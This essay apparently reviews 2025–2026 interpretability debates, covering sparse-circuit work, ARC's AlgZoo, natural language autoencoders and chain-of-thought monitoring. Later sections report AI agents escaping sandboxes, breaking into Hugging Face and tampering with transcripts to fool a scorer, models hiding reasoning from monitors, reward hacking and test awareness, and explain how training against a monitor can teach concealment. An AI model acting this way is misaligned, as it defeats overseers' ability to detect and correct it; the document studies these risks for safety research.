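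This is the experiment's best evidence against the pragmatic critics, because the explanation predicted behaviour that the researchers had not used to find the circuit. But the success is small, and someone might have found the same weakness just by trying lists of different lengths.

Gao compares these circuits with one published in 2022 for indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". That circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out the model's other main type of layer. Gao says the new circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The new test is also slightly stricter, because the 2022 researchers averaged over prompts for the task, so the frozen components could still carry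 whatever those prompts had in common. But they were explaining an existing model, while OpenAI trained new ones to be easy to explain. Gao acknowledges this difference and guesses that the method can be extended to existing models.

Some early evidence supports this. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar edit for a second task had a weaker effect.

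A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an equally capable dense one. The researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models ever to reach the frontier. They also hand-picked the three circuits they studied because these looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

Knowing the task in advance also helped the researchers. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough that the researchers think they could have understood it without task-specific data. The bracket circuit's components have hundreds, and the researchers doubt they could have traced that circuit without such data. Someone searching for an unknown hidden goal would have no task to start from.

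Gao hopes that small models will reveal patterns that recur in large ones, so that researchers could learn from a fully interpretable GPT-1 how to build an interpretable GPT-2. The paper also suggests training a bridged sparse model only on an important subject such as deception or refusal. It concedes that this might not reverse-engineer a frontier model but says it could still support an argument that the model is safe. Nanda's team could endorse that project by the team's own criteria.

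### Whether large models have simple explanations

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Some sceptics had already reached a similar conclusion. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott called mechanistic interpretability a "misguided quest" in the title of a May 2025 essay. For critics like these, Google DeepMind's change of course seven months later was overdue.

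*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes the view that as AI systems grow, explanations of them must eventually become too complex to be useful. It argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that "AI researchers should be as ambitious as biologists." The comparison with biology also supports Nanda's approach, because biologists have produced vaccines and antibiotics without a complete account of a single cell, and his team hopes for much the same kind of success. An AI agent that relies on other programs is also no longer a closed system, so that part of the argument doesn't apply to it.

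ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026 in response to this debate, tests the ambitious programme at the smallest possible scale. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, is a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. It published a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC spent longest on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. At each step, such a network updates its hidden neurons h with the next number x:

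h(t+1) = ReLU(A·h(t) + B·x(t))

A and B are matrices of weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last number, a third matrix converts h into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer.

ARC defines exactly what it means to explain such a network. The researcher must work out the network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples and counting the errors. For a full understanding, the explanation's total surprise, measured in bits, should also be no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. This total includes the surprise of each fact used in the explanation and any surprise that remains about the accuracy. A fact that had an even chance of being false adds one bit. The limit rules out an explanation that merely lists everything the network does.

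| List length | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | About 99.99% | Full understanding |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full understanding |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial understanding |

For the smallest network, ARC checked the signs and sizes of the weights and divided the possible inputs into six regions. In four, the network always gave the right answer. In the other two, its accuracy depended on a pair of coefficients that were equal to within about one part in 2,000. This near-equality implied an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation took about 40 bits, which ARC considers a plausible match for the optimisation involved.

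This approach doesn't scale directly, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. In the 432-parameter network, ARC found some neurons that track the largest number so far, and others that track what the largest would be without one of the positions. ARC used this idea to build a larger network by hand, which reached 99% accuracy. But it had understood only five of the trained network's 16 neurons, and couldn't use what it knew to make a good estimate of that network's accuracy.

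ARC challenged other researchers to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy as precisely as random testing does with the same amount of computation. It would consider success a major breakthrough, though it thinks full understanding would be even harder. Readers who took up the challenge explained more of the network, partly by observing its behavior, but the work they posted did not include the estimate ARC asked for.

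ARC's standard is much stricter than the one most interpretability researchers use, and a network can be understood well enough for many purposes without meeting it. But large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so fully understanding such a model would presumably require understanding how it does them. ARC criticises ambitious researchers for putting too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. ARC is looking for an algorithm that produces such estimates automatically, and says its approach may not count as interpretability because no person needs to understand the result.

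### Training an AI to do the interpreting

Jacob Steinhardt, co-founder of the research nonprofit Transluce, also drops the requirement that a person understand the whole model. In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (December 2025), he argues that the pragmatic side is right to test its work on real behaviour but neglects how networks build complex computations out of simpler ones. In his view, the ambitious side takes this structure seriously, but its approach is indirect and may not succeed.

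Steinhardt's alternative is to train an AI assistant on a task it can do well only by learning about another model's internals, such as predicting what happens when someone changes them. The assistant could then improve with more data and computing power, as other AI systems do. Its design must also let people extract what it has learned.

In Transluce's Predictive Concept Decoders, for example, an encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of active concepts. A decoder learns to predict the model's output from this list, and then to answer people's questions about the model. Because the decoder has no other access to the activations, people can inspect the evidence for its answers. Steinhardt considers this the real value of sparse features, whether or not they solve superposition.

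This is one answer to the objection that no human can hold all the detail, because the assistant holds it instead. But Steinhardt only presumes that an assistant with enough data and capacity would understand the model completely. It might instead learn shortcuts that predict ordinary behaviour well but fail on the rare cases that matter for safety. People can check many of its answers by experiment, but a claim that a model has no hidden goal is much harder to check.

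### Galileo's telescope

David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab at Northeastern University, objects to the pragmatic turn for a different reason. In *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) divides the lab's research into three kinds. The most pragmatic is looking for gaps between what a model outputs and what it represents internally. The second is helping people learn from AI so that they keep understanding the world. Bau considers this the most important kind and thinks researchers do too little of it. The third is studying scientific questions, such as what thinking and meaning are.

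Bau defends the third kind with a story about glass. In 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making lenses for spectacles, which transformed people's working lives. In 1608, a Dutch spectacle-maker combined lenses into a spyglass. Galileo built a better one and showed the Venetian senate that it could reveal ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, and the senate doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing practical to find, and saw moons orbiting Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity, because for the first time people have a second example of intelligence, and they can take it apart.

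A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he had long been concerned with whether the Earth orbits the Sun and hoped the telescope would help settle it. Bau agreed, added this context to the essay, and said that some questions matter more than others. That brings Bau closer to Nanda's team, whose exploratory projects also start from curiosity and end with a test. Practical work also played a part in the story, since the lenses came from spectacle-making and a military use for the telescope earned Galileo a raise. A single success also does not show how many curious people found nothing, or how much time a field can give to curiosity if it may have only a few years.

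### Can researchers plan a breakthrough?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, made a related objection in a comment on Google DeepMind's post. He expects that asking about theories of change, impact and results within ten years steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had developed the theories. Another reader pointed out that open-ended curiosity also helped create the dangers safety researchers now worry about.

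Google DeepMind's answer is to give exploratory projects a fixed amount of time before they need a proxy task, to balance exploring with exploiting what researchers already know. Researchers can then follow their curiosity for weeks, or for months in a group like Lindsey's. Newton's and Darwin's work took years, so this doesn't fully meet Ngo's objection. Whether it is good enough depends on whether AI safety can wait for such discoveries and whether other groups will keep looking for them.

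Ngo also complained that much of the AI safety field no longer tries to solve the problem of misaligned AI, and saw pragmatic interpretability as a step in that direction. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that many people do expect partial measures to reduce the risk substantially, and that the vast majority of progress comes from such measures. Shah thinks that monitoring the chain of thought, for example, could prevent a catastrophe, although developers might not know in advance that it would work.

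Ngo then distinguished science from engineering, and both from work that mainly produces evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. In Ngo's view, pragmatic interpretability aims to be engineering but may end up as persuasion. For example, research on stopping models from behaving differently in tests could help developers fix those models, or it could only produce more convincing demonstrations that they misbehave. Ngo argues that engineering without a deep theory of intelligence relies on luck and can easily do harm, though not that everyone will die without such a theory. Ngo also considers mechanistic interpretability one of only two areas of AI safety that seem robustly good. Shah answered that any part of the field, including the scientific part, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but that the field as a whole substantially reduces the expected risk.

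How much partial measures help in combination depends on whether they fail in the same cases. If three checks each miss a fifth of dangerous models and their failures are unrelated, fewer than 1% of those models will get past all three. If the checks all miss the same models, the second and third add nothing. This could happen if a model knows how its developers test it. Neither Ngo nor Shah offered evidence about which case is more likely.

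### The ambitious programme in late 2026

Gao admitted that neurons and connections chosen at random from the whole sparse model were much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) examines single weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models and in other small sparse and dense models. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense ones. This is progress on Gao's problem, but the same weight can do different things in different circuits, so explaining weights one at a time doesn't explain how they work together. It also doesn't reduce the compute needed to train sparse models.

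Commercial interest has grown faster. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke several times with Goodfire in the summer, while OpenAI staff were struggling to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Goodfire reportedly turned down the acquisition because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

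On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will examine OpenAI's models from within the company. Goodfire's researchers will analyse the models' internals, mainly for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". OpenAI is asking for something like Gao's debugger, but for specific problems in frontier models, where partial understanding may be enough. The work is mainly for OpenAI's staff, but Goodfire will also publish findings as it proceeds, which could show whether analysing internals catches problems that OpenAI's other tests miss.

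## Will cheap tools keep working, and do today's models stand in for future ones?

Method minimalism works only while researchers can find what they are looking for with simple methods. A proxy task is useful only if success on today's models predicts success on later ones. Gao had argued that many pragmatic methods would stop working as models changed, and by December 2026 there was direct evidence about one of the simplest methods, reading the chain of thought.

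### Models write down less of what they do

In its December 2025 post, Google DeepMind called reading the chain of thought "remarkably convenient and powerful". The method works partly because a model that can't solve a problem in a single pass has to put intermediate results into words, which a monitor can read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended such monitoring as imperfect but promising, warned that it might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

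The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tracked the problem since. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute's *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026, drew on 25 interviews with experts and described how oversight was likely to erode. On 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

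According to 凤凰网科技's news report on the tests, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models had managed problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes at most. The times measure difficulty for people, and solving a maths problem silently is not the same as planning sabotage silently. But developers can no longer assume that a model must write out a plan of moderate difficulty.

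AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use, without such instructions.

In another experiment, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can do. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. A newer model from an unnamed developer, which AISI calls DERWENT, scored 32%. The 45% excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of its runs across all sandboxes. If it refused equally often in each sandbox, about one in six of its runs in the weakest one ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release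 version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions.

This monitor looked only at the model's actions, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a monitor that also read the reasoning would have caught. It does suggest that developers who lose the chain of thought can't rely on monitoring actions alone. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

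The developers report the same trend. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The best recent argument for reading the chain of thought comes from the year's most serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were working on a cybersecurity benchmark when they escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later wrote that the chain-of-thought monitor it now uses, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) uses OpenAI's account to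 answer a physicist who had cited the incident as proof that monitoring doesn't work.

Henry's account of the investigation also shows the weakness of written evidence. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to fake, edit or delete these transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out better ones it had missed.

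Henry searched the reports by METR and OpenAI, 142 pages in all, and found no mention of activations or interpretability. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Henry therefore objects to calling the model unreadable when, as far as the reports show, nobody had tried to read its internals. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that anyone who tried would have succeeded. Google DeepMind thinks existing interpretability techniques struggle most with long agentic episodes that involve many tool calls.

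Simple monitoring could still work if black-box monitoring declines, because probes are simple white-box tools. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The researchers built probes that detect this signal in real time. If the result holds up on new models and new kinds of cheating, researchers could keep to method minimalism by moving from one simple tool to another. Goodfire sells such tools, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

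### How a model can learn to pass its monitor

A developer whose probe detects cheating will be tempted to train the model until the probe stops firing. The trouble with this can be put in one line. Suppose training rewards the model with

R = T − λM

where T is the score for completing the task, M is 1 if the monitor detects cheating and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the penalty. Suppose too that honest work completes the task 60% of the time and cheating always completes it. Honest work then earns 0.6 on average, detected cheating earns 1 − λ, and undetected cheating earns 1. Any penalty above 0.4 makes detected cheating worse than honesty. But no penalty, however large, makes undetected cheating worse, because the penalty never applies to it.

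Training may still produce an honest model if honest work is easier to learn than concealment. The reward alone doesn't guarantee it, and the developer can't tell from the monitor whether the model became honest or learned to conceal its cheating. White-box monitors have the same problem, because a model could keep cheating while its activations shift away from the direction that a probe detects. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on a tool that translates activations into text, raises the same concern. If developers reward a model for activations that look harmless when translated, they may teach it only to produce activations with harmless-looking translations, which would make the tool less useful for audits.

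Using a monitor only to block actions avoids most of this pressure, because blocking doesn't change the model's weights. Some pressure remains if developers repeatedly discard versions of a model that fail a check and release one that passes. Developers can keep one monitor out of both training and selection and use it as a final check, but they have to avoid adjusting the model each time it fails. Evasion can also arise without training, as in the July incident, when agents tampered with their transcripts to get past a scorer that didn't exist.

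### Choosing a stand-in for future models

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Google DeepMind applies the law to research as well as training, using the example of the lie detector that catches only written confessions. AISI's test of omitted reasoning makes this example less hypothetical, since recent models can leave a specified thought out of their writing when asked.

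The team advises researchers to keep testing their own proxy by asking how it could differ from the real goal, what they would miss by looking only at it, and what happens on different data. Researchers can also make a task harder in ways that resemble the future. For example, people may be unable to judge a superhuman AI's output, so researchers can choose not to let themselves read a current model's outputs and show them only to a weaker model. The team would rather wait on some problems, such as detecting deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words. It considers this problem extremely important but thinks nobody knows enough about what such models will look like to study it productively.

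One reader thought researchers should be able to go without a proxy task if they could explain both why one should be hard to find and why the work was still worthwhile. The reply under the post was that this was reasonable but "a high bar".

The team prefers to study natural behaviour in real models rather than model organisms. The comment *I support the “focus on downstream tasks” pivot* argued that model organisms will usually be the better proxies, because future systems will differ from current ones in ways researchers can already name: they will be expensive to evaluate, aware of their situation and possibly scheming. The commenter's example was the prefill attack, which might work now only because current models don't try to detect it. Researchers could teach a model about such attacks, through training or in the prompt, and then compare prefilling with white-box methods. The ranking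 might be the reverse of the one on ordinary models.

One of the post's authors replied that current models already show awareness of their situation and that a model that is costly to evaluate is easy to simulate, but was more doubtful about simulating a schemer through prompts. The author supported building a model organism to test a specific property that researchers expect in future models, but doubted that open-ended exploration of it would produce general findings. The commenter agreed about exploration, but still thought that researchers who develop methods should use model organisms more. The author preferred to use a real model wherever one shows the problem, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with evaluation awareness.

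By the end they disagreed mainly about how to test methods, and evidence from 2026 partly supports each position. OpenAI's agents tampered with their own records unprompted, so researchers no longer have to build a model that does this. That favours testing methods on natural behaviour. But METR had no complete list of the alterations, so it couldn't tell how many it had missed. With a model organism, researchers know what they put in and can count what a method fails to find. However, training on narrow data may leave traces that make the planted property easier to detect than one that arose naturally. Failure on a model organism therefore probably reflects a weakness in the method, but a method that succeeds still needs to be tested on a real model.

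### Anthropic moves towards near-term safety work

Anthropic's interpretability team had long pursued the ambitious programme. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had substantially shifted its priorities over the previous year towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and how training generalises.

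Much of this matches what Nanda's team had recommended a year earlier. Anthropic starts from problems that its safety staff have now, such as explaining why Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions it wasn't allowed to take. Its planning horizon is much shorter than the roughly ten years Nanda's team allowed.

The change is only partly independent support, because Lindsey commented on drafts of Google DeepMind's December 2025 post and his group's work was its main example. It shows that a second leading team found the pragmatic case persuasive, which is weaker evidence than a count of problems solved. Opinion was still unsettled on LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared. LessWrong reviews each year's posts a year later, and in December 2026 a prediction market gave the post a 45% chance of finishing in the top fifty for 2025.

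The update counts against relying on the chain of thought. Lindsey expects black-box monitoring to get worse as models do more of their thinking internally, and therefore argues for improving and deploying white-box monitors quickly. Nanda's team never proposed relying on one method, and it advises researchers to move on when a simple one fails. But that advice works only if researchers notice the failure, and a chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it looks the same whether the model has no bad intentions or has stopped writing them down. Researchers therefore need a white-box check before the black-box one has visibly failed, which is earlier than a strict reading of method minimalism would suggest.

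### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are the most developed attempt to provide such a check. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents them as an answer to a practical problem with SAEs and circuit tracing, whose complicated outputs still have to be interpreted. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues describe the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

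1. Researchers record an activation from the model they want to study.
2. A language model called the activation verbalizer turns the activation into a written description.
3. A second language model, the activation reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the two together to bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original.

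The two language models in an NLA start as copies of the model under study. The design resembles an SAE, with a paragraph of text in place of the list of latents. Researchers don't have to label examples or decide in advance what to look for, so NLAs are suited to finding unknown problems, where probes are of little use. But NLAs are far from minimal, since they require two more language models and a round of reinforcement learning.

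NLAs are again trained to minimise reconstruction error, the measure that Google DeepMind regretted using for SAEs, but this time the researchers also tested the method on tasks. On three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they revealed traits of a user, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from context. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, NLAs helped its auditors diagnose worrying behaviour and find cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. The descriptions showed signs of this belief on 26% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, according to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*.

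Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to AI agents that had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. The agents did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data. This matters because Google DeepMind had criticised the earlier hidden-goal exercise for letting researchers search the training documents. The evidence now covers both a model organism with a known answer and a real model whose answer the researchers didn't know, which is roughly the combination that the two sides of the exchange on proxies had asked for.

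A simpler white-box method from the same team may compete with NLAs for some purposes. The Jacobian lens reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. It does this by averaging Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by grouping similar activations, fitting a Jacobian to each group and learning to ignore the groups that give poor readings. The result is one matrix per layer, so applying it takes very little computation. The improved lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier lenses. A comparison with NLAs on the same audit would be more useful for the pragmatic case.

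### Can researchers trust the text?

The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* uses NLAs to argue against the whole pragmatic approach. It cites limitations that the NLA paper acknowledges. The verbalizer is a black box, so nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of a description. It might also make inferences and describe something the activation doesn't contain. A safety team could then read that a model was thinking about being tested when it wasn't.

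The need to rebuild the activation gives some protection, because a description that is wrong throughout should produce a poor reconstruction. It doesn't rule out individual false statements, since the reconstructor could learn to ignore them and the training doesn't directly reward true text. A better safeguard is to confirm findings by other means, as the paper's case studies do with other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer, so auditors should validate even recurring themes. Used this way, an NLA suggests hypotheses, as SAEs did, but in readable text, and it is less suitable for unattended monitoring.

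The blog post argues more broadly that researchers can judge interpretability by whether it teaches them something about the model or by whether it improves a chosen metric, and that pragmatic researchers will end up caring only about the metric. Working with internals takes extra effort, but their methods still have to beat black-box methods that don't require it. The work that survives will then be whatever beat the baseline, whether or not it improved anyone's understanding. According to the post, NLAs may fail by both standards, and researchers should commit to one.

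Google DeepMind had partly anticipated this warning by allowing proxy tasks that test understanding, such as finding a hidden goal, where scores improve because someone learned something about the model. But the warning is still partly valid, because a team under pressure to show results could choose metrics that are easier to improve. The complaint that methods require unequal resources depends on how well the black-box baselines perform. If models keep writing down less of their thinking, those baselines will get worse, and the resources needed to read internals will be easier to justify.
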